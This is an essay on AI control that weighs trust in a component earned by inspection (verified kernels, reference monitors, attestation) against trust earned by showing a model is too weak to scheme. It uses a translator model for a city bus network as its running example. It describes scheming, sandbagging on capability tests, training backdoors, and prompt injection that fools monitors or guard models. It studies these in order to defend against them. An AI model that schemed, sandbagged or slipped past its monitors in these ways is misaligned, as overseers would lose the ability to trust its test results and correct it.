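# Trust from weakness and trust from auditability in AI control designs

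## Two reasons to trust a part of an AI system

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work out of an AI system that might be working against its users. Control designs usually surround that system with parts the designers trust, so the designers need a reason to trust those parts. In computer security, engineers have long trusted a part after inspecting it, testing it or proving that it meets its specification. This is trust from auditability. Control researchers more often trust a model because they judge that it lacks the abilities it would need to deceive anyone, which is trust from weakness. Both reasons are relevant to any design that places a small model between people and a much more powerful system.

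### The translator and the solver

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined an advanced AI system that designs the mass transit system of a new city. Its developers test it in isolation on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and each time it produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think whether these results should satisfy the developers depends on whether the system contains human models, meaning models of human thinking and behaviour, such as a prediction of which designs people will approve. They would more readily trust a system without such models, because one that models its judges may end up optimized for their approval instead of for good transit.

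Suppose, as a variation on their case, that two systems share the work. A powerful solver designs the network. It is human-blind, meaning that it works only on routes and travel times and that its builders left out human modelling (any representation of what people believe, want, approve of or overlook). Because the solver cannot take a request in ordinary language, a small model, the translator, turns the city's wishes into a formal specification, which is a statement of the task precise enough for a machine to check a solution against it. The translator then describes the solver's design in plain language.

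Kumar and Garrabrant's case has no such part. They did recognize that someone would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't refer to people. Under a strict stance against human models, as they describe it, only humans or systems that don't model humans would do this work. The translator doesn't meet that condition, since it needs at least some knowledge of what people mean.

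Existing software gives a fair idea of what the solver would receive. Holliday, El-Geneidy and Dudek (2024), in *Learning Heuristics for Transit Network Design and Improvement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a search algorithm for bus networks that a neural network guides. Its input is a set of possible stop locations, the driving times on the streets between them, and a table $D$ whose entry $D_{ij}$ gives the number of trips people make between places $i$ and $j$. Its output is a list of routes. Some path must link every pair of places for which $D_{ij}$ is above zero. The user fixes the number of routes and the minimum and maximum number of stops on each, and no route may pass through the same place twice. Within these limits the algorithm looks for the network with the lowest cost:

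$$C = \alpha w_p C_p + (1-\alpha) w_o C_o + \beta C_c$$

$C_p$ is the average passenger's trip time. $C_o$ is the total driving time of all the routes, a stand-in for operating cost. $C_c$ is a penalty for trips left without a path and for routes with too many or too few stops, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The constants $w_p$ and $w_o$ put the two times on a common scale. The city can set the balance between its riders and its budget only through $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1.

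Holliday and colleagues tried the method on data from Laval, a suburb of Montreal with about 430,000 residents, which they divided into 632 areas. They asked for 43 routes, as many as the existing network runs in the morning rush hour. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the new networks cut average trip time by 30% and total driving time by 19% in simulation. With $\alpha$ at 1, where only passengers count, trip time fell by 52%. The program ran on a desktop machine and poses no danger. The translator's partner would take the same kind of input but be a far more capable solver.

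Even this input contains some information about people. The Laval table came from a survey of residents' recent journeys, so it reflects where they live and where they need to go. Kumar and Garrabrant note more generally that seemingly independent tasks leak a little information about the human motives behind them. "Human-blind" is therefore a matter of degree, and a very capable solver could probably infer something about its users from a table of trips.

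### Why the city has to rely on the translator

In Laval the researchers did the translating by hand, and their choices at this step settled a lot. The survey included trips between places that the existing buses do not connect, and the researchers set those entries of the table to zero to keep the comparison with the existing network fair. That is reasonable in an experiment, but the edited table gives a solver no evidence that the trips existed, and a network that does not serve them satisfies every constraint. The researchers also chose to add a flat 300 seconds to a trip for each change of bus, whether the rider is a commuter or a wheelchair user. Holliday and colleagues remark that riders are widely thought to refuse trips with three or more transfers, yet the formula counts these trips as made, and they account for about a third of all trips in the networks designed with $\alpha$ at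 0.5.

Suppose the mayor now asks that everyone be able to reach the hospital. The translator might write this as a demand for a path to the hospital from every area with recorded hospital trips. An area whose residents stopped going because no bus would take them has zero trips in the table, so the specification doesn't cover it. The solver returns a network and a machine confirms that it meets the specification, but those residents still can't get to the hospital by bus. Amster (2026), in *claimcheck*, describes the same failure in software: if the specification requires less than the author wanted, a proof that a program meets it "is worthless but passes every check".

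The entry for "correctness" in the National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* of computer security terms distinguishes between a program being correct with respect to its specification and a specification being consistent with its requirements. The solver's work can satisfy the specification perfectly even when the specification fails to meet the requirements. Only the translator's work affects whether the specification fits what people wanted.

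Researchers in software verification face this problem now that language models write specifications as well as code. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls automatic translation into formal language promising but says it "only relocates the trust problem", since the translation process makes mistakes too. There is also no correct answer to check the translation against. Engineers can test code against a specification, but according to *Intent Formalization* (2026), the only authority on the specification is the user, whose intent exists only in the user's head.

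Users could read the specification themselves as a safeguard, and formal methods researchers have often claimed that people can do this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested the claim with 62 participants, most of whom had little or no background in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case gave a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold at which times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They averaged 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three possible answers.

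The pattern of participants' mistakes is more worrying than their average accuracy, because they were usually right about sound specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which a safety check is meant to catch. Writing the formulas in English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred that format. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

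The game was new to everyone, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures predict how well people would check real robots. The user study of *SpecSyn* (2026), a system in which a language model writes specifications for real programs, had a more encouraging result. In it, 17 graduate students with relevant coursework rated the system's specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing its purpose. But a reader can rate a specification as clear without being able to spot what is missing from it. The participants who knew formal methods in the capture-the-flag experiment seem to have had this problem, and a city council would have less training than either group.

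The design that comes back is no easier to read. For Laval, it would consist of 43 lists of area numbers, some with dozens of entries, and no resident could tell from them whether her trip to the clinic had become longer. She has to rely on the translator's description, which may repeat the fault in the specification. If the translator overlooked the areas without recorded hospital trips at the start, it will quite likely report that everyone can reach the hospital.

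### "Trusted" in computer security

A security engineer would call the translator trusted on these facts alone, without judging how good it is. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. The security policy is a short statement of how the system is to be protected. His example, which would suit a bank, requires debits and credits to balance in every transaction and two managers to authorise any transaction over $1,000,000. He illustrates the difference between trusted and trustworthy with an imagined employee of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, who is caught selling secret cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee was trusted, because the agency's secrets depended on him, but he was not trustworthy.

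Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, describes trusted components as the ones "that can hurt you". He reports that in the 1980s a component was called trustworthy if it came with evidence that it could not violate the policy. Anderson's definition is slightly different, since a component may be trustworthy even if no one can show that it is.

A system's trusted computing base consists of every part whose failure or malice could break the system's security policy. Engineers try to keep it small enough to verify. Gollmann observes that people have to trust such a base, with no guarantee that it is trustworthy. Suppose the policy for the bus project is that the city builds only a network that does what its people asked for. The trusted computing base then includes the translator, the program that checks designs against the specification, and whatever confines the solver to its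 technical domain.

The arrangement is appealing largely because the solver's skill at design can stay outside the base. Finding a good network is very hard. For a benchmark city with only 30 possible stops and 12 routes, Holliday and colleagues estimate that there are about $4.3 \times 10^{127}$ possible networks. But an ordinary program can score any given network, and a design that breaks the specification fails the check whether the solver erred or cheated. However, the check covers only what is in the specification, which the translator wrote.

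### "Trusted" in AI control

Control researchers call a model trusted when its developers are confident that it is not working against them. They worry about scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Shlegeris (2024), in the talk *AI Control*, describes schemers as AIs that strategically pursue some long-term goal against our interests. How to assess the likelihood of scheming is still a research problem, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists better "trustedness evaluations" among the work it wants done. Developers therefore tend to rely on an indirect argument. Scheming takes strategic thinking and some knowledge of one's own situation, so a model that demonstrably lacks these abilities is very unlikely to be scheming.

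Under trust from weakness, a developer treats its weak models as trusted and its capable models as untrusted. In a typical control design, a weak model reviews the actions a capable model proposes and passes some of them to a human.

An untrusted model may still be aligned, in the sense that it is not trying to defeat its developers' safety measures. It counts as untrusted because it is capable enough that the developers cannot rule out scheming. Better evidence could change its status without any change in the model. A trusted model should not be working against its developers, and if one is, the developers have misjudged it.

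The control sense of "trusted" requires evidence, and in that respect it is closer to what Gollmann calls "trustworthy" than to what security engineers call "trusted". But the evidence concerns only malice. A weak model can pass every test for inability to scheme and still mistranslate half of what the city sends it. If the city instead used one of the most capable models available as its translator, that model would be trusted in the security sense from the first day, because the whole project would depend on it, but untrusted in the control sense. Gollmann warned of trouble when fields that use the word differently have to work together, and both security and AI control would apply it to the translator.

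### How good a translator can be trusted

The city must rely on the translator, so it needs reasons to trust it. Inspection and weakness both favour a small, limited model, but translation requires more capability. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could turn vague tasks into correct specifications without modelling humans.

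The hospital request is a small example of this. A good translator would notice that "everyone" includes people who have stopped travelling. It would also ask the mayor how long a sick person can be expected to wait at a stop, which the Laval formula does not represent. Both require human modelling, that is, understanding what people mean and what they forget to mention. A model that does this better will generally be larger and more capable, which makes it harder for its developers to inspect and harder for them to describe as too weak to scheme. It is an open question whether any model can be small enough to inspect, or weak enough to trust, and still notice the missing bus to the hospital.

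## Earning trust by inspection

Security engineers worked out how to earn trust by inspection long before anyone proposed using a language model as a component. They state a security policy and identify the parts of the system whose failure could break it. They then redesign the system to have fewer such parts, verify those that remain, and make sure that the software that runs is the software they inspected.

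The idea of isolating the critical parts goes back to early time-sharing computers, which many people used at once. In *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, Weissman set out to build the security controls as a separate part of the system, so that people could check whether they were correct, complete and reliable. The alternative was to search the whole system for flaws and fix them, which cannot show that no flaws remain.

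### Drawing the boundary

The policy has to be stated first because it determines which components are in the trusted computing base. Suppose an operating system's policy is that no program may read another program's memory. A web server running on that system is outside the trusted computing base, since the operating system will enforce the policy even if an attacker takes over the server. If the policy is instead that customers of an online shop can't see each other's orders, the same web server is inside, because it controls which orders each customer sees.

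The bus project's policy is that the city builds only a network that does what its people asked for. Under this policy, the trusted computing base includes more than the translator and the checking program. It includes the operating system and the processor that run the checker, since a fault in either could turn a failed check into a pass. It also includes the table of trips. According to the Orange Book, the evaluation criteria that the US Department of Defense issued in 1985, a trusted computing base depends partly on "the correct input of parameters related to the security policy". If the hospital trips are missing from the table, that input is incorrect, and no improvement to the checker would make up for it.

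The base would be much smaller if the city adopted a narrower policy, requiring only that no design reach its builders unless it meets the specification on file. The base would exclude the translator, because a bad translation produces a bad specification without breaking this rule. It would contain only a checker and a delivery channel, which engineers know how to inspect, but the policy would no longer guarantee that anyone can get to the hospital.

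### The reference monitor

Engineers usually shrink a base by gathering its decisions in one place. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, made this approach standard under the name of the reference monitor. (This is James P. Anderson, not the author of *What Is Security Engineering?*.) A reference monitor checks every attempt by a user or program to use a resource such as a file, and allows or refuses it according to the policy. It has to meet three requirements:

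- The system always invokes it, so that no request can go around it.
- It is tamper-proof, so that the programs it controls can't alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse completely.

The Orange Book took over these requirements and demanded them for its highest ratings.

The bus project's checker would be a reference monitor if it met all three requirements. It would fail the first if the planning office also accepted designs by email, and the second if the solver could edit the checker or the specification. The third looks easy to meet, because for a specification like the one for Laval, the checker only has to test a few rules about routes and stops, and would probably fit in a few hundred lines of code.

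An operating system is far larger, and most of the effort goes into deciding what can be moved out of its critical part, the kernel. The kernel runs with the processor's highest privileges, so it can undermine everything else. A microkernel is a kernel reduced to the bare minimum. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a microkernel in which device drivers and the software that decides how to share out memory run as ordinary programs. The kernel keeps only the mechanism that carries out those decisions.

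Klein and colleagues point out that the memory software remains part of the trusted computing base even though it has left the kernel. Moving it out lets them verify it separately, relying on what they have already proved about the kernel. Likewise, running the translator in a sandbox, where it can reach only the solver and the mayor, limits what else it can damage, but under the broad policy the translator is still part of the trusted computing base.

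### What it took to verify seL4

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein and colleagues believe it was the first complete general-purpose kernel with a formal proof that its code meets its specification. They wrote the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, without saying how. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the kernel itself. Between neighbouring levels the team proved refinement, which means that the lower level does only what the higher level allows. They reasoned in terms of Hoare triples, written

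$$\{P\}\; S\; \{Q\}$$

which state that if condition $P$ holds before the program step $S$ runs, condition $Q$ holds afterwards. Refinement guarantees that every property of this form that holds for the abstract specification also holds for the C code.

About 80% of the properties the team proved concern invariants, conditions that must hold whenever the kernel is between operations. For example, each link in the list of waiting programs must point back to the right neighbour. The team had to prove that the functions that handle the list maintain this condition and that no other kernel code could accidentally damage the list. Such proofs take a lot of work when everything in a program can affect everything else, so the designers simplified the kernel to make it provable. For instance, it runs on a single processor with interrupts mostly switched off.

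Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel will never crash or perform an unsafe operation, and that its specification predicts its behaviour in every situation. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, startup code, cache management and hardware worked correctly. They had also proved that the kernel's access controls are secure, but only for a high-level model that they had not yet connected to the main proof. A version for the x86 processors common in desktop machines had no proof at the time.

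Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports that the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, documentation, coding and verification together took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2009), one of the kernel's designers, broke this down in a set of slides. Writing the first version in C took two weeks, and testing and debugging it took two months. Verifying the kernel took 12 person-years, and building the proof tools took another 10. He estimated that a repeat with the tools in place would take 6 person-years.

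Verifying the kernel's 7,500 lines took 12 person-years. At that rate, a checker of a few hundred lines would take well under one person-year, and probably less than the rate implies, because kernel code is unusually entangled. Heiser put the practical limit for the method at about 10,000 lines.

His count of errors suggests what the effort achieved. Testing found 16 errors, and verification then found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification, which can be as faulty as any program. Although two months is a short time to test a kernel and more testing would have found more errors, the proof exposed ten times as many faults in the code as the tests did.

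A machine-checked proof also shows exactly what is missing from it. In Isabelle, the word "sorry" marks a theorem assumed without a complete proof, so the seL4 team could count what remained. They removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, according to the project's history. Nobody needs to trust the people or software that found the proof, because Isabelle can export it in a form that a small, simple program can check independently. The bus project treats its solver the same way.

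The proof has to be maintained, because any change to the code can invalidate part of it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that they had kept the proof current for almost a decade as the kernel changed. They could do this because a change to one function leaves most of the proof valid. A developer who retrains a language model may alter all of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and has no comparable way to tell which earlier findings about the model still hold.

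### Running what was inspected

The 2009 proof covers source code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why this gap matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler can contain a hidden alteration that adds a secret way in whenever it compiles one particular program, such as the one that checks passwords. The password program's source code will show nothing wrong. Reading the compiler's own source code may not help either, because the compiler was produced by an earlier copy of itself, which can pass the alteration on to each new version without any trace in the source.

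Thompson argued that reading a program's source code can't rule out backdoors inserted by the compiler, though he did not claim that ordinary compilers insert them. An inspector also needs some reason to trust the tools that built the program, and the tools that built those tools.

A model's weights are even further removed from readable source than machine code is. Training produces them from a program and a very large amount of data, so an inspector who understood every line of the program would still not know what the weights do. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists tampering with a model's weights and planting backdoors during training among attackers' goals. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger, and inspecting clean training code would not reveal one introduced through the data.

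Attestation addresses a different problem, how to check that a particular machine is running the software an inspector approved. As the machine starts up, each stage computes a hash of the next stage before handing over to it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A protected chip records the hashes and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. Someone far away can then compare the signed hashes with those of the approved version.

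*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, proposes a chain of this kind as future work. Before two machines exchange anything, the chain would let one confirm that nobody had replaced the other's security layer or rolled it back to an older version.

Attestation proves only which software started. If a doctored compiler built the approved version, attestation will confirm that the doctored version started. A hash taken at start-up can't show whether an attacker has since taken over the program, which is presumably why Zou and colleagues also want monitoring while the system runs. The proof is also only as trustworthy as the chip and keys it relies on. In Zou and colleagues' design, a central registry signs every agent's identity, and they call theft of its signing key catastrophic for that part of the system.

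Attestation could let the city confirm that today's translator has the same weights as the one its developers tested last month. The comparison should include the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, because the same weights can behave quite differently under other instructions. Attestation would not show whether the tested translator was good at detecting missing hospital trips.

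### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

Designers of AI agents have begun to apply the procedure to systems in which a language model uses tools, such as a browser or an email program, to carry out tasks. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) find that the model often becomes a central part of the trusted computing base. They call such a base "probabilistic and opaque" because the same request can produce different outputs, and people often can't fully interpret how the model arrived at them.

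Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison with the no-execute bit, a safeguard in ordinary processors that marks an area of memory as data. The processor then never runs anything in that area as instructions, however cleverly an attacker has written it, so engineers can build other defences on top. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether anyone could build a defence on a no-execute bit that worked only with some probability. Training a model never to do something gives that kind of safeguard, and how often it holds depends on the inputs and the context.

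Their example is a reference monitor that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time. If its errors were random and independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ forbidden requests got through would be

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 63% for 100 requests and 95% for 300. An attacker who can try again at no cost will therefore get in fairly soon.

Real attackers can do better than this, because a model's errors are not random. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a language model turns its input into points in a continuous space, where attackers can use search and optimization to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. An input that works once may well work again. The 99% is an average over test cases, so it is a poor guide to how the monitor will handle a case that an attacker picked because the monitor gets it wrong. No one can currently prove that a language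 model will always enforce a policy, whereas the seL4 team could prove this for their kernel.

A 1% error rate is more alarming when people are looking for errors to exploit, and public projects attract people with something to gain. The city might tolerate a translator that accidentally misread one request in a hundred, as it tolerates human planners who do the same. But a property developer who wants a bus stop outside his new building could submit a comment to the public consultation that contains a sentence addressed to the translator. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. Several of the 11 attacks on real agent products that Christodorescu and colleagues describe worked this way.

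They recommend correcting the model with outside information that an attacker can't change and that doesn't vary from run to run. One system they cite, SkillFence, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. In two others, CaMeL and FIDES, the model first writes a program for the task, which standard analysis tools can then examine. Ordinary software can likewise analyse the translator's specification before anything happens, because it too is a formal text. But they think building provable defences on a probabilistic base is difficult and perhaps impossible.

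### Keeping the model outside the base

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, conclude that the model should be kept out of the trusted base. They argue that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will distinguish its instructions from the material it reads, because both reach it in a single stream of text. Even the markers that label a passage as a developer instruction are text that an attacker can imitate. A well-designed database avoids this problem by receiving commands and data through separate channels.

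In their design, Trinity, the model can only propose actions from a fixed list, such as retrieving a document or sending an email. A gate that contains no language model then computes

$$\sigma(a, p, c) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

from the action $a$, its parameters $p$ and the context $c$, which includes who is asking and how sensitive the information is. If the answer is "allow", a trusted program carries out the action. Suppose a research assistant reads a PDF with hidden text telling it to email a secret key to an attacker. The model may fall for this and propose the email. The gate refuses, because the key carries a "confidential" label and nobody has cleared it for release. No persuasive wording can change the outcome, since the gate doesn't interpret wording.

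Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action if the gate is correct, always invoked and free of language models. The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions, which are close to the requirements on any reference monitor. In practice, it shows that inspection should focus on a few conventional programs, which people can test and perhaps prove correct. It is less clear whether a system built this way would be pleasant to use. The paper sets targets, such as blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but does not report measurements against them.

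The guarantee also covers only authorization, meaning which actions the system permits. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. In the bus project, such a gate could prevent the translator from altering the table of trips or writing to anyone but the solver and the mayor, even if the property developer tried to make it do so. But writing specifications is the translator's job, so the gate would allow a specification that gives the developer his bus stop or leaves out the hospital trips.

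### Does a model belong in the base?

Zou and colleagues also put the agent's model outside the security layer, which checks everything that enters or leaves the model. Most of the checks are fixed rules. For example, when an agent uses a tool, the operating system blocks access to any file or network address that the rules did not list in advance. But two checks are language models. A "semantic firewall" judges whether incoming text is trying to manipulate the agent, and a "validator" judges whether a proposed action fits the user's stated goal when the rules can't settle it.

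Zou and colleagues leave these two models out of their formal list of the base, but count them as part of it in their discussion of limitations, because the models affect what reaches the agent and what the agent may do. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how well the two models resist attack in this role. They also describe their base as large, and they have neither minimized nor formally verified it. Dehghantanha goes further and counts the agent's own model as part of the base.

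| Source | Conventional parts of the base | Language models in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Vu | Action parser, policy engine, information-flow checker, tool adapters, audit log | None |
| Zou and colleagues | Identity registry, local security kernel, three adapters, operating-system hooks, cryptography | Two classifiers |
| Dehghantanha | Tool sandboxes and validators, storage for passwords and keys, index of private documents | The agent's own model, with its system prompt |

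Much of this disagreement is about what the policy should require. Bhattarai and Vu want to prevent forbidden actions, which a gate can do regardless of the model's reasoning. Dehghantanha also wants the agent to keep following its intended goals, which no system can guarantee if an attacker controls the model's weights. Dehghantanha can consistently call the same model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation because, in Gollmann's terms, the model is trusted without being trustworthy.

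Even when the policy is the same, researchers still disagree about whether a model should do any of the checking. Bhattarai and Vu think that if a guard model reads the same text as the model it guards, attackers can fool it too. Zou and colleagues accept that their classifiers can fail and count on the other layers to limit the damage. They also ask whether they could drop the validator if the fixed rules became expressive enough.

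The answer probably depends on what the validator's approval can do. A model that can only refuse actions the rules have already allowed can't make the system less secure, although it may be a nuisance. AgentKernel's validator has more influence because it decides cases that the rules pass up to it, and a wrong approval may mean that a human is never asked. It still can't give an agent more than its signed permissions, so the worst it can do is approve an action that the agent was permitted to take but the user didn't want.

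The translator could do the same kind of damage, with less to limit it. Fixed rules can't determine whether a specification matches what the mayor meant, and Zou and colleagues give that sort of question to their validator for this reason. No later component would reject a specification that is well formed but wrong. The city can verify the checker, isolate the translator and attest to both, but under its broad policy it would still need evidence about the model itself. No one has produced a proof like seL4's for a language model.

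## Earning trust by showing that a model is too weak to scheme

Trust from weakness depends on an inability argument, a structured case that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. The translator's developers would have to show that it could not work out a plan for hiding and pursuing goals of its own. They would not have to show what its goals are.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe how a developer could build such a case. They break the risk from scheming into three factors:

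$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will})$$

A developer making an inability argument tries to show that the first factor is small. Evidence that a model shares its developers' goals would lower the second, but Balesni and colleagues think the science of alignment is too young for a safety case to rest mainly on such evidence. Control measures lower the third. A developer could also argue that a scheming model would be too weak to do serious damage even without control measures. That would be hard to argue for the translator, because under the city's broad policy a bad specification would itself be serious damage.

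### Building the argument

The developers first list the abilities a model needs in order to scheme. According to Balesni and colleagues, a model with a goal and a strong incentive to scheme must first realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it and can affect whether it succeeds. It must then see a reason to act on this, and be able to do so. It might behave as the overseers want for now, try to escape or disable the oversight, or try to change what the overseers want. A translator that secretly favoured one bus company would have to understand that the city can replace it, and that an obviously biased specification would give the city a reason to do so.

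Where this reasoning takes place also matters. Some models could scheme only by writing out the plan in words that a monitor can read. Others might disguise the plan in innocent-looking text, or reason without producing any text that the monitor sees. A developer may therefore be able to argue that a model cannot scheme in a particular setting, for instance because it must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning first.

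The next step is to build tests for each ability on the list. One proposal is a multiple-choice quiz that asks how an AI with hidden goals should behave and includes questions about the model's own situation, such as what share of its code humans read before running it. The quiz takes little effort to run, but it covers only what its writers thought to ask. Balesni and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to confirm that a list of dangerous abilities is complete, and that tests must resemble the real setting closely enough to predict behaviour there.

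Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail because the instructions were unclear or it lacked a tool it would have when deployed. Balesni and colleagues recommend giving it the best available supporting software, correcting its mistakes over several rounds, and fine-tuning it (training it further on examples) with correct answers wherever these exist.

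The developers should also set a threshold well below the score that would worry them. To use invented figures, if they think a translator that answers 70% of the strategy questions might be able to scheme, they might stop calling it too weak at 50%. The margin allows for better elicitation methods that may be discovered later, and for progress before the next test. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" in this way. If a model stays below one, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either.

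A finding that a model is too weak to scheme applies to one version of the model in one setup, so it can't be relied on indefinitely. More training, a new tool or a memory of past conversations could supply a missing ability, and small models in general keep getting stronger. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing at regular increments of general capability. They would investigate if a larger model suddenly did worse than a smaller one on a test of dangerous abilities.

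Even a sound result covers only plans that the model would have to devise itself. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person could fine-tune a model to carry out a plan it could never have thought of.

### Faking weakness

An inability argument relies on a model failing tests, but a capable model could sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. The engineers who verified the seL4 kernel didn't have to account for this, because a kernel can't deliberately underperform.

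Some control researchers think that the strategy quiz would be very hard to sandbag. It has known right answers, so testers can fine-tune the model on some of the questions and then score it on the rest. This training pushes the model towards correct answers, and a model that knew them would find it hard to keep getting them wrong. The researchers are also less concerned about better supporting software here than in other tests, because the scheming they fear most takes place inside a single forward pass, which is one run through the network to produce the next fragment of text. They argue that a model is probably safe if it can't answer the questions in one pass even after fine-tuning.

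One objection to this argument is that a model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to spread its planning over many passes, so it might manage a strategy too complicated for a single pass. Such planning is tolerable as long as people can read the text the model writes along the way, and proponents of the argument conceded that it fails if models get secret scratchpads. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are now common, so the objection matters more than it did when the argument was new.

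Another objection is that a model might deceive without working out a strategy for it. People often appear more loyal to their employers than they are, and a model trained to imitate human writing could pick up this habit without understanding why it is useful. The habit would probably be clumsier than a strategy fitted to the situation, but a test of strategic reasoning could miss it.

Balesni and colleagues discuss three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging. Developers can show that the model lacks the ability to sandbag, but this is circular when the test is meant to measure the abilities that sandbagging requires. They can monitor its reasoning for signs that it intends to underperform, which works only if the reasoning is visible. Or they can try to prevent sandbagging, mainly by fine-tuning the model on correct answers.

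Fine-tuning depends on its own assumptions. The model must be unable to resist the training, and Balesni and colleagues think such resistance may be far beyond current systems. The example answers must come from a source at least as capable as the model and must suit the way the model works best. If a model solves physics problems best by simulation and the examples all use algebra, training may lower its score. The training questions should also come from the same distribution as the test questions. This is easy to arrange for a multiple-choice quiz but harder for a task with many steps, where the model's earlier actions take it into situations that the examples did not cover.

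Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in practice in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their red team prepared five versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team confirm that these versions still had the ability being tested. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A blue team had to say which versions were sandbagging.

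The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models. It got two of the five right, still worse than guessing.

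The training was much more successful than these scores suggest. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not reveal which models had been sandbagging. That is a serious problem for an investigator, but it matters much less for an inability argument, which depends more on how well the model can do than on why it did badly before. If the translator still fails the strategy quiz after this kind of training, its developers have much better evidence of inability than an ordinary failed test would provide.

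Taylor and colleagues urge caution about this result. A model trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to. The study involved only ten models, counting a practice round, and its tests had clear correct answers. Training on demonstrations of other tasks did not work, so testers need correct demonstrations of the task they are testing. They can write these for a quiz, but it is less clear what a correct demonstration would be for a long task such as slowly winning a mayor's confidence.

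### How much a failed test is worth

Some invented numbers show how much sandbagging can weaken the evidence. Suppose the developers have 1,000 models like the translator and believe that 20% of them, or 200, are capable of scheming. They give each model a test that incapable models fail 95% of the time and capable models fail only 10% of the time, through bad luck or poor elicitation. Of the 800 incapable models, 760 will fail. So will 20 of the capable ones. The chance that a model is capable although it failed is therefore

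$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.80} = \frac{20}{780} \approx 2.6\%$$

Now suppose that some capable models sandbag, so that half of the capable models fail the test. Then 100 of them fail along with the 760 incapable ones, and the chance that a failing model is capable rises to 100 in 860, or 11.6%. That is more than four times the earlier chance, though the developers would see the same failed test in both cases.

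Giving more tests may not help. If capable models fail only by accident and each accident is independent, failing a second test reduces the chance that a model is capable from 2.6% to about 0.3%. But a model that sandbags, failing one test on purpose, will probably fail the next one too. Suppose that 89 of the 200 capable models always fail deliberately and the others fail 10% of the time, which again gives about 100 failures on the first test. After a model fails a second test, the chance that it is capable is still 11.1%. Effective fine-tuning would help more than any number of extra tests, since it could bring that chance back down towards 2.6%.

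The starting estimate is just as important. If developers thought a very small model was only 2% likely to be capable, a failed test would lower that estimate to about 1%, assuming the same rate of sandbagging. If they thought a leading model was 80% likely to be capable, a failed test would lower the estimate only to about 68%. Trust from weakness is therefore much easier to establish for a model that developers already thought was weak.

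### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an external review of that argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

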